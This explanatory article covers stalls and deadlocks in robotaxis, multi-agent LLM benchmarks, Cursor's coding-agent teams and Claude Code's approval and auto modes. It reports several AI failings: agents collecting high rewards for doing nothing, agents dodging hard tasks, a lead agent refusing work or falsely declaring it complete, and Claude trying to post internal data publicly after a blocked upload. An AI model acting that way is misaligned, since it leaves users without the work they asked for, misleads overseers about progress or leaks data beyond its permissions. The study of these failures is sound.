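Nobody outside the companies and their regulator can work out how often robotaxis stall per mile. The CPUC, the California commission that received the blackout filings, only recently began requiring companies to report such stops in detail, and Waymo treats its regular figures as confidential. Waymo voluntarily released the blackout count after first refusing, but did not say how far its cars had driven that day.

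Zoox, a smaller robotaxi company, had 935 stoppages and 50,433 trips with its driverless cars in the second quarter of 2026, or about one stoppage for every 54 trips, according to a copy of its official data at Platform Aeronaut. The copy does not include mileage. Some of the stoppages may have been harmless, since the state's definition covers quiet side streets as well as busy junctions.

Waymo is much bigger. Customers in California requested 3.9 million trips in the last quarter of 2025, and it completed 95.5 percent of them, or about 3.7 million, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. The 1,593 stops were few compared with that total, but they all happened within 11 hours in one part of one city during an emergency, which a quarterly average would hide.

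Waymo's crash record is the best argument for its cautious defaults. The company told the supervisors that its cars have 88 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than human drivers do. A forum post titled *Autonomous driving safety* reports from Waymo's national figures that, over 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026, its cars had an injury rate 82 percent below that of human drivers in comparable conditions. Many people would accept a few long stops if they meant so many fewer injuries.

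These comparisons don't show that the stops prevent the injuries. Driverless cars would have fewer crashes than human drivers even if they stopped less often, because no one is driving them drunk or while looking at a phone. Unless there is a collision, crash statistics also leave out harm that stalls cause indirectly, such as when an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late or a driver has to steer into deeper water.

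### Cars that should have held back

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026 because they had failed to stop when they should have. It called their operation on freeways an imminent hazard to public safety. *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* (Popa, 2026) describes the two incidents that the department cited. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

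The patrol cars were running a rolling road block, in which police weave slowly across all the lanes to keep drivers behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because it seemed obvious that they did not want to race. He thinks the incident shows that driving is a social behaviour as well as a set of rules.

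Waymo paused freeway rides in every city it serves and then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, which in practice means it has to change their software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives two reasons: the cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and they had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

Similar problems had occurred before. In May, seven Waymos drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco area. Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might enter construction zones because they failed to recognise them or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The second cause means that caution about one danger can lead a car into another. An earlier recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerned cars that stopped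 for a school bus and set off again while its lights were still flashing.

Floods produced both kinds of error in the same year. Months before the car stopped on Oak Street, Waymo told the regulator that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). As a temporary remedy, the company tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps.

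Unless a car gets better at telling safe scenes from dangerous ones, changing its risk threshold *θ* can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Too much or too little caution is therefore too simple an explanation. Waymo had made its cars more assertive by 2025, but it is unclear whether this contributed to the freeway incidents.

Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 unusual scenes, of which 900 are safe to drive through and 100 are not. The software gives each scene a danger score, and the car stops if the score is above a limit. Scores for safe and dangerous scenes each follow a bell curve, with the average for dangerous scenes two standard deviations higher. In the last row, better recognition raises that gap to four.

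| Software | Needless stops in 900 safe scenes | Times the car drives into 100 dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Low limit (cautious) | 450 | 2 |
| Higher limit (bolder) | 143 | 16 |
| Better recognition | 20 | 2 |

The bolder setting avoids two-thirds of the needless stops, but the cars drive into danger seven times as often (eight times if calculated from the rounded figures). Better recognition avoids nearly all the needless stops without any extra danger. The DMV's condition for lifting the freeway ban also concerns recognition, since Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

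## Standstills and needless pauses among software agents

In an agent built on a language model, the model chooses each step, such as editing a file, running a test or sending a message. Software agents share files, tools and tasks that only one of them should handle at a time. Two coding agents can deadlock when each has locked a file the other is waiting for, just as database transactions can deadlock over locked records.

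Teams often consist of copies of one model, so the symmetry argument largely applies to them. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies in the same position may act differently. They do so less often when the model is much more likely to choose one action than any other.

### Five copies at the philosophers' table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers puzzle, using five copies of a model as the philosophers. At each step, a copy saw the state of its two nearest forks and its own record of meals. It chose to take the left fork, take the right fork, put down whatever it held, or wait. A copy with both forks ate automatically and gave them up. The instructions named the puzzle, explained deadlock and asked the copies to avoid it.

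An episode lasted at most 30 steps, and each model played 20 or 30 episodes under each set of rules. The table shows how many ended in deadlock.

| Model | All choose at the same time | Copies take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 77% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 25% | 0% |
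| A program choosing at random | 13% | 0% |

When all five chose at the same time, every model deadlocked more often than the random program, although GPT-5.2's difference could be due to chance. There were also too few episodes to rank the models reliably.

A strong preference for one hand is enough to cause most of this. If each copy reaches left with probability *q* and right otherwise, the first step ends in deadlock with probability *q*⁵ + (1 − *q*)⁵. This probability is 6 percent if the copies have no preference, 33 percent if they reach left four times in five, and 90 percent if they reach left 98 times in 100. A model can therefore have some randomness and still behave almost like a deterministic program.

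DPBench defines deadlock broadly. It counts an episode as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and no copy has two, although a copy could still put its fork down at the next step. It also counts episodes that run out of time.

Claude's deadlocks under turn-taking were of this slower kind. In those episodes, its copies chose to wait in about 36 percent of their actions, compared with 11 percent for Gemini. Most of their other actions were failed attempts to take forks, and no copy got two forks or put one down. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to a habit of waiting, not to weaker reasoning. Grok showed a milder form of the habit. Taking turns kept even the random program from deadlocking, so the cautious habit caused the deadlocks here.

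### Changes that ended the deadlock

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to help Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often. The copies still chose at the same time.

| Change | Episodes in deadlock | Meals per 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 4 |
| One round of messages before each step | 87% | 4 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 17 |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% | 18 |
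| Advice to wait a turn or two now and then | 0% | 8 |
| A fixed order based on seat numbers | 0% | 22 |

A single round of messages probably fails because all the copies announce their plans at once. If all five announce that they will reach left, they learn of the problem only when it is time to act. Three rounds let them respond and revise their plans. The copies did what they had announced only 76 percent of the time, but that was enough. The extra rounds required four to five times as many calls to the model.

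Letting the copies see the previous three or five steps made no measurable difference. They can learn from a shared history that they keep clashing, but not which one should give way.

Under the fixed order, even-numbered copies reached right first and odd-numbered copies reached left first, which prevents a circular wait just as numbering the forks does. This order produced the most meals and needed only one extra paragraph of instructions. But it also distributed the meals least evenly, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 1 means that all copies ate equally often. Irregular waiting produced fewer than half as many meals, and random back-off lowers output in other settings too.

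Deadlock also became rarer at a larger table, falling to 10 percent for Gemini and 17 percent for Llama with ten copies. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that a table of ten has many possible arrangements and only one is deadlocked, so the copies are less likely to end up in it. That explains the random program's results better than a model's. Ten copies that always reached left would deadlock as surely as five, and ten that did so 98 percent of the time would still deadlock on 82 percent of first steps. Gemini's copies must have behaved less uniformly at the larger table, but the experiment doesn't show why.

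The table shows how changes to messages and instructions affected only this one model, so other models may need less help or respond differently. To use a fixed order, a developer also has to know in advance what the agents will compete for. That is easy with five forks, but harder in a software project where agents discover which files they need as they work.

### A high score without a meal

When the instructions contained no goal, Gemini's copies deadlocked in all 20 episodes and ate nothing, but they still received a perfect fairness score because no copy had more than another.

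A second study in June shows the same problem in a reward, the score that a training program tries to raise. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, had copies of a model take turns in a shuffled order for five rounds. Eating was now an action of its own. Each episode earned a reward of

*N* + 0.5*M* − 0.3*V* − 0.1*W*.

*N* is 1 if the episode ends without deadlock and 0 otherwise. *M* is the number of meals divided by 25, the total if every copy ate once per round. *V* is the variance in meals between copies, and *W* is the share of actions in which a copy deliberately waited. The table gives averages over 30 episodes with five copies.

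| Model | Episodes in deadlock | Meals per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 90% | 0.2 | 0.09 |

Mistral-Small came third without a single meal. Its copies chose to wait only 6 percent of the time and spent the rest on actions such as picking up forks and putting them down again, or reaching for forks that others held. This looks like livelock, though the averages can't prove it.

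The formula rewards outcomes in which nobody eats. Each copy has only five turns, and a meal takes three, two to pick up the forks and one to eat, so no copy can eat twice. If no copy deadlocks or deliberately waits, the possible rewards are as follows.

| Copies that eat | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.10 |

A table scores lower when one, two or three copies eat than when none do, because the penalty for inequality outweighs the credit for the meals. A model would have to feed at least four copies to score higher than it would by doing nothing, and even the most successful model averaged fewer than three meals.

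The clearest case was a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose replies the software could not read as actions. Its copies never touched a fork, yet they received the full reward of 1.0 under all nine tested combinations of table size and episode length. The largest term in the reward is a safety property that a program can satisfy by doing nothing. The other terms, which were meant to represent progress, were too weak.

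The study shows that this reward can give high scores for no progress, but it does not show that the reward taught a model to be idle. After Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained the Qwen model by trial and error with this reward, it deadlocked slightly more often and ate less. But its average reward also fell, by an amount that could be due to chance, so it had not learned to collect the bonus for avoiding deadlock. The training was also a single short run of 16 steps. Giving the bonus only when someone eats would be an obvious fix, but they did not test it.

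The June study also covers newer models than DPBench does, but the two sets of deadlock rates aren't comparable. When agents took turns, GPT-5.4 deadlocked in about half its episodes in the June study, while GPT-5.2 never did in DPBench. However, the June study used a different turn order, different actions and much shorter episodes. Neither study includes the models Anthropic and OpenAI have released since, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

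### Twenty coding agents with the output of three

The puzzle is artificial, but developers of large agent teams report similar trouble. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran hundreds of agents on one project in early 2026. At first, all the agents were equals. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To prevent two agents from claiming the same task, each had to lock the file before changing it.

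The agents held the lock on the file too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and some changed the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

If each agent needs the lock for a share *h* of the time a task takes, a team of any size can finish at most 1/*h* times as much work as one agent. An output equal to that of two or three agents would be consistent with each agent holding the lock for a third to a half of its working time. In that case, adding a twenty-first agent would only have lengthened the wait for the lock.

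Cursor then removed the locks. Any agent could read the file, but its change failed if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. Agents no longer blocked each other with forgotten locks, but they began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. They were busy for long periods without making progress. Correcting a comment carries almost none of the risk of conflict and failure that a hard task does, so each agent could act sensibly on its own and still leave the hard work undone.

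#### Planners and workers

Cursor solved most of these problems by giving agents different roles. Planners divide the project into tasks, and workers carry them out. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account of the same project, Lin explains that workers don't communicate with each other. Each one changes its own copy of the code and sends a report to the planner that requested the task.

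Separate copies remove mutual exclusion, one of the four conditions for deadlock, because many workers can edit the same file at once. The workers still have to combine their changes, and Cursor initially had one agent check and merge everything. With hundreds of workers, that agent also became a bottleneck, so the company removed it and let workers resolve conflicts themselves.

Roles did not prevent every needless pause. In one version, a single lead agent had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the project was finished. It would go to sleep at random, refuse to assign more than a few tasks, or declare the work complete too early. Lin thinks this happened because it had too many jobs at once.

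Another standstill arose at Cursor, which required all code to be fully correct before an agent could save a change. One typing error could halt the whole system, and agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. The requirement was close to a stop-if-uncertain rule with a threshold *θ* of zero. The company now accepts a small, steady number of errors, and Lin recommends having an agent clean up a copy of the code before release.

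The final system saved about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak. That rate doesn't rule out livelock, since agents that kept undoing each other's work would also save many changes. The agents also produced a web browser that mostly ran, which is better evidence against livelock, although the browser had flaws and Cursor didn't intend anyone else to use it. Cursor, which sells tools for coding agents, changed the models and instructions along with the team structure, so its account can't show how much each change helped.

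### Waiting for a person

Most coding agents can ask the person they work for when they are uncertain. Asking is the simplest remedy, as it was for the robotaxis at dark traffic lights, and it fails for similar reasons when nobody answers.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined why the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a blog post about the study by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1 percent. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

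From a sample of 500,000 turns, Anthropic lists the most common reasons why Claude stopped by itself:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent)
- to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21 percent)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 percent)
- to request a missing password or other access (12 percent)
- to get approval before acting (11 percent)

These reasons differ in how badly the agent needs an answer. An agent may be unable to continue without a password, but it could often choose between two reasonable approaches on its own and change course later. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. It also concludes that models could handle more independence than people currently give them.

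The study measured how long Claude worked before stopping, but not how long it then waited. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so someone at the keyboard could often answer without much delay. The wait can be much longer when nobody is there. If an agent starts an overnight job at eleven, asks a question at twenty past and gets its answer at eight the next morning, the job is delayed by almost nine hours, though the question may take only ten seconds to answer.

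#### Approval by habit

A person who is present to approve an agent's requests may also stop reading them. Claude Code originally asked people to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high rate does not necessarily mean users were careless. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they pay more attention to a decision about the whole task than to each command.

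Anthropic had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the company replaced one of the agent's ordinary requests for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests. An agent that asks more often may therefore make each request less useful as a safeguard.

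The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer with a real database. But real users also avoid the agent's requests, starting a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips them. A rule that makes an agent ask about everything can lead people to switch it off.

The company now uses "auto mode" as the default for most subscribers. A second program checks each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Simon Willison, an independent developer, agrees that constant requests tire people out, but points out that the remaining 11 percent would still have gone through. The comparison also comes from a company promoting its own product.

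Auto mode makes waiting less common but does not eliminate it. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. This limit prevents an agent from trying forbidden actions forever, which would be a livelock between the agent and its checker. But the self-driving company Nuro, among others, runs agents in this mode overnight, and an agent that reaches the limit at midnight may have nobody to ask until morning.

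### What developers ask of their models

Developers also try to influence these choices by writing documents that describe how a model should behave. Suppose an agent is tidying a company's files overnight. Its user has told it to delete "the old backups", but two folders fit that description.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) recognizes that waiting for a person can cause real delays in long tasks. Claude should look for ways to reduce these delays, such as leaving a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are easy to reverse. It should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action. In the example, the agent would note its question, sort the other folders and delete neither backup until it had an answer.

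An agent that works on other tasks while it waits for an answer keeps most of the benefit of asking and loses less time. This fails if all the other tasks depend on the answer. It can also delay other agents. For example, if an agent locks the file system and then pauses to ask a person who is asleep whether to delete something, the other agents have to wait until that person answers.

The constitution also asks Claude to bring work to an orderly close, or at least get a person's attention, when activity continues around a settled question or when nobody seems to know that a process is still running. This guards against livelock because the agent can leave a loop without first proving that it will never end. However, an agent may mistake slow progress for no progress and give up too early.

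OpenAI's Model Spec places more weight on working out what people want. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) says that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the document describes how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform how a model understands what people intend. The agent with two backup folders might find a message from last week that shows which one the user meant.

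An agent that can infer a user's wishes from context needs to ask fewer questions, and Claude might be able to avoid many of its stops to clarify a request or offer a choice this way. This works less well when the context is thin or misleading, because the agent must either ask anyway or risk a mistake such as deleting the wrong folder. Context about a user's wishes also doesn't settle which of two agents should use a file first. If both are copies of one model with the same information, good judgment may lead each to conclude that the other should go first.

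Microsoft puts human control first in its draft code of conduct. The 37-page document is meant to guide the development of its models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under this rule, an agent that lacked permission to delete backups would have to report that it couldn't finish the task, even if it had found a password that would let it continue.

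Anthropic describes an incident inside the company that shows what such a rule is meant to prevent. Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. This would have moved its task forward but leaked company data. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

Failing openly can also be better for a team than waiting. An agent that reports failure can release its locks, and a planner can reassign the task, whereas an agent that waits may keep both the locks and the task. But if the planner keeps reassigning the task to copies with the same permissions, each copy will fail too, and the task won't get done even though every agent follows the rules and reports honestly.

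## Fallback rules that preserve both safety and progress

An agent that has stopped, asked a question or reported a failure still needs a rule for what to do next. One such rule compares the cost of going with the cost of waiting. The agent goes when

*p* · *H* < *c* · *W*,

where *p* is the probability of a conflict if it goes now, *H* is the harm a conflict would do, *c* is the cost of each second of waiting, and *W* is the number of seconds it still expects to wait. Both sides can be measured in seconds of lost time, as in the game of chicken.

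### When waiting costs more than going

If a person lingers near the doorway and the delivery robot's risk estimate stays at 3 percent, above its 1 percent threshold, the robot waits forever because its rule doesn't change with time.

Suppose the robot uses the cost rule instead. It moves slowly, so a bump counts as 1,000 seconds of waiting, and going now therefore counts as 30 seconds on average. In this robot's experience, 90 percent of delays are brief, lasting 2 seconds on average, and 10 percent are stand-offs, lasting 60 seconds on average. Within each kind, the chance that a delay ends in the next second stays constant, but the longer a delay has lasted, the more likely it is to be a stand-off.

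| Seconds waited so far | Chance that it is a stand-off | Expected further wait | Highest risk the robot accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7.8 s | 0.8% |
| 2 | 23% | 15 s | 1.5% |
| 5 | 55% | 34 s | 3.4% |
| 10 | 93% | 56 s | 5.6% |

The last column, *cW*/*H*, acts as a risk threshold *θ* that rises with time. It passes 3 percent after 4.4 seconds, and the robot goes. A fixed threshold of 1 percent amounts to assuming the remaining wait is always 10 seconds, however long the robot has already waited.

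The rule makes this robot go a little too early, because it compares going now only with waiting until the doorway clears. The robot could also wait one more second and then decide again. Waiting that extra second is worthwhile as long as the doorway has more than a 1 in 30 chance of clearing in that time, since a clear doorway spares the robot a risk valued at 30 seconds. A robot that uses this test goes after 11.4 seconds, and its average loss per encounter falls from 7.8 seconds to 5.4.

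In this example the threshold never rises above 6 percent, because even a stand-off is expected to end within another minute. A robot facing a 20 percent risk would keep waiting unless it could reduce the risk by edging forward or find another door. If a collision could kill someone, a designer might set *H* to a million seconds, and the threshold would never exceed 0.006 percent. But if a stand-off cannot end by itself, *W* has no upper limit, so the designer has to cap the threshold.

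Two copies of this robot on either side of the doorway make the same estimates, so both start after 4.4 seconds, see each other and halt. If they then reset their clocks, they repeat the loop from the timer model. A difference in *c* would make them start at different times. If A is carrying hot food and counts each second of waiting as two, it starts after 2.0 seconds, early enough for B to notice and stay put. If both were carrying hot food, they would start at the same time again.

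### Detecting a lack of progress

A robot can look for a tie before anyone has stopped. Chen and Chandra (2025), in *LIVEPOINT*, measure how symmetric an encounter is. Let *x*ᴀ and *x*ʙ be the positions of two robots and *v*ᴀ and *v*ʙ their velocities. The measure is the angle

*ℓ* = arccos [ (*x*ʙ − *x*ᴀ) · (*v*ᴀ − *v*ʙ) / ( |*x*ʙ − *x*ᴀ| |*v*ᴀ − *v*ʙ| ) ].

This is the angle between the line from A to B and A's velocity relative to B. It is zero if the two are heading for the same point at the same moment. (Chen and Chandra print one of the differences in the opposite order, which would give 180 degrees, but they describe a symmetric encounter as one where the angle approaches zero.)

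Suppose two robots, A and B, approach a crossing at right angles, each 2 metres away and moving at 1 metre per second. The angle between their relative velocity and the line joining them is zero. LIVEPOINT treats any angle up to 0.3 radians as a likely deadlock and responds by changing a robot's speed but not its path. If B slows to half its speed, the angle rises to 0.32 radians, or about 18 degrees, which is just above that threshold.

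Halving the speed is enough because the faster robot only has to clear the crossing before the slower one reaches it. If each robot has length *l* and starts at distance *d* from the crossing, the faster one must travel *d* + *l* before the slower one has travelled *d*, so it must be at least 1 + *l*/*d* times as fast. This ratio is 1.25 at a distance of four robot lengths and 2 at one length.

Chen and Chandra simulated two small drones meeting 50 times at a doorway and 50 times at an intersection. With LIVEPOINT, which changes the drones' speeds, both drones got through every time. At the doorway, one reached its goal after 9.1 seconds and the other after 11.7. Without the speed changes, the drones collided in all 100 runs. Another planner, which enforced fixed safety limits but had no way to break a tie, deadlocked in all 50 runs at the intersection.

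These results are less conclusive than they look. Each method had the same outcome in all 50 runs of a given scenario, so the runs may have been nearly identical. The simulator also updated the first drone before the second in every cycle, and the second slowed down more, so this fixed order may have helped break the symmetry. Chen and Chandra's proof that there is a single best speed change excludes robots with exactly equal speeds, which need a tie-breaker most.

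The measure can't detect a standstill that has already begun. Two stopped robots have no relative velocity, and because the software's formula includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, it then gives 90 degrees, far above the threshold. To detect such a standstill, a robot needs to track its own progress, for example by checking whether it has come at least a metre closer to its goal in the past ten seconds. This check also catches many livelocks, because a robot that keeps backing up and driving forward again gets no closer. But it raises false alarms at red lights and in traffic jams, so the robot also needs a way to recognize normal waits.

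### Limits, signals and tie-breakers

Once a robot has detected a stand-off and reached its time limit for waiting, it should move to the next step of a plan, not be forced to go. A car that sets off after 30 seconds regardless of what is in front of it could crash. The timer also has to keep running through false starts, because if every brief movement resets it, two machines in a livelock never reach the limit.

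The agent should first signal whether it will go or give way, for instance by backing up a little to show that it is giving way. It should then keep to that choice for a set time unless going becomes dangerous. This rule fails if the other party misses the signal or if both offer to give way at once.

To break a tie, two cars from one company can compare serial numbers by radio, while cars from different companies have to use something they can observe or wait a random time before trying again. Müller used simulated warehouse robots to compare fixed rules with strategies the robots learned by trial and error. The learned strategies did better in complex, congested layouts, particularly when the robots trained together and then acted separately. In simple or roomy layouts, fixed rules remained competitive and needed less computing. A company can more easily use a learned strategy inside its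 own warehouse than on a street, where other drivers know nothing about it.

### Where to stop, and what to do if nobody answers

The harm from waiting, *c*, depends on where the agent is. A car waiting at the kerb delays only its passengers, but at a junction it may hold up a bus or an ambulance. On a rail crossing, waiting can be fatal. A designer can therefore give the car a different fallback for each place, and a default for when it asks for help and nobody replies.

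| Situation | Fallback | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|
| At the kerb | Stay | Keep staying |
| At a junction | Ask, while watching for a safe gap | Cross slowly when the way is clear, then pull over |
| Before a rail crossing | Enter only if there is room on the far side | Stay off the tracks |
| On a rail crossing | Leave at once by whichever side is clear | Do not wait for a reply |
| After possible contact with a person | Stay and call for help | Stay and call the emergency services |

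This requires an up-to-date map and working sensors. If the car's estimate of its location is wrong, it may choose the wrong fallback, and a car with damaged sensors may be unable to reach a better place.

The last column matters because a request for help can go unanswered for a long time, as in the San Francisco blackout. The car needs a time limit for the reply and a default that remains safe if the whole fleet uses it at once, since a hundred cars told to pull over on the same street would soon run out of space at the kerb. Letting a car proceed without an answer also weakens human control, so it suits questions that the car can usually settle alone, such as a confirmation check at a dark traffic light.

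### A combined procedure on a narrow street

Suppose two driverless cars from different companies meet head-on in a street where parked cars leave room for only one. Both use the following procedure, with illustrative numbers:

1. Time how long the car has gone without progress, and do not reset the clock after false starts. After 10 seconds, treat the encounter as a stand-off.
2. If the car may have touched someone, or cannot see the space it would move into, keep it still and call for help. Skip the other steps.
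3. If there is room to continue, go when *p* · *H* is below *c* · *W*.
4. If there is no room, find the distance back to the nearest gap between parked cars. Wait one second for every 5 metres of that distance, plus a random extra of up to 2 seconds. If the other car reverses first, stay put.
5. Otherwise, switch on the reversing lights, back slowly into the gap, and let the other car pass.
6. If both cars start reversing together, stop, double the range of the random extra, and return to step 4.
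7. If neither car has given way after 30 seconds, ask remote assistance. If no answer comes within another 30 seconds, use the default for the place.

Car A has a gap 12 metres behind it, and car B has one 30 metres behind it. Neither car can see how far the other would have to reverse. After 10 seconds, A waits another 2.4 to 4.4 seconds, and B waits another 6 to 8. A therefore starts reversing at least 1.6 seconds before B would, so B has time to notice.

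If A's random extra delay is 0.6 seconds, A starts reversing 13 seconds after the cars met. It needs 8 seconds to cover the 12 metres at 1.5 metres per second, and perhaps 6 more to pull in. B then takes about 10 seconds to drive past, so the street is clear about 37 seconds after the cars met. The car with the shorter distance to reverse gives way, even though neither car knows the other's distance.

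If both gaps are 12 metres away, only the random extra wait can keep the cars from starting together. With a reaction time of half a second, they start together in 44 percent of first attempts, 23 percent of second attempts and 12 percent of third attempts, so all three attempts fail in about one encounter in 80. Starting together does little harm, because the cars are backing away from each other.

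The procedure also works if B never reverses, because A will. If a van has pulled up behind A, B reverses the longer distance. But if there are vehicles behind both cars, neither can move, and step 7 refers the problem to a person. If no one answers, the cars' only safe default is to stay where they are with their hazard lights on, which makes no progress.

### The case for a plain stop

Each added step gives the car another way to be wrong. An engineer can check a plain stop by testing the brakes and confirming that the wheels stop. To check a pull-over, the engineer also has to know whether the car will recognise a cyclist beside it, a child behind it or a person underneath it. The car often starts to pull over just after something unexpected happens, when its perception of its surroundings is least reliable.

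A stopped car also lets people decide what to do next. They can look at the scene, ask a bystander or lift the car. If the car moves on its own, they may lose that choice before anyone has understood what happened.

#### The Cruise accident

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a crash that happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023, using an investigation that Cruise had commissioned and partly redacted. An empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. The light turned green, and a pedestrian began to cross the far side of the junction against her own signal.

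| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk while the robotaxi is accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | She stops because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.8 | The impact throws her into the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
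| 0.2 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped with a rear wheel on her. It could have dragged her up to 100 feet if a slipping wheel had not triggered the stop. The Nissan's driver fled. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

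The robotaxi moved because its software had misclassified the collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that, after a crash, the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it in place, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classified this crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over. A mapping error also contributed, according to Koopman. One of the car's cameras showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them.

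The waiting-cost rule would not have prevented this by itself. With a person under the car, *H* is very large, so even a small *p* would favour waiting. But software that mistakes the crash for a side impact may set *p* close to zero. Under the narrow-street procedure, possible contact with a person is therefore enough reason to stay still, regardless of the delay.

The car had stood still for only a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, and seem to have understood almost at once that it had hit someone. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision, even under public pressure to keep traffic moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

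Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked streets, and Koopman thinks this could have motivated engineers to make the cars clear the road quickly. He also faults the car's driving before the crash. It more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, and could still have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she reappeared there.

Cruise recalled 950 copies of the software. With the new version, the car would have stayed still. The company estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. An error that rare is hard to find in road tests, which strengthens the argument for a fallback with fewer steps.

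California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise's investigators partly blamed a poor internet connection for this. General Motors, which owned Cruise, later stopped funding the robotaxi service, according to a California State Assembly background paper for a hearing, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

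### When standing still is the greater danger

The accident shows the danger of moving after a collision, when someone may be under the car. But most stops don't follow a collision, and a car that stays in a live lane exposes others to a different risk. In December 2022, ten months before the accident, federal regulators began investigating Cruise cars that braked unexpectedly or became immobilized, Smart Cities Dive reports. In 2024, the company recalled the software in all 1,194 of its US vehicles because it could make a car brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or vehicle approached from behind. NHTSA also received reports of the opposite failure, in which Cruise cars hit pedestrians or encroached on them in crosswalks.

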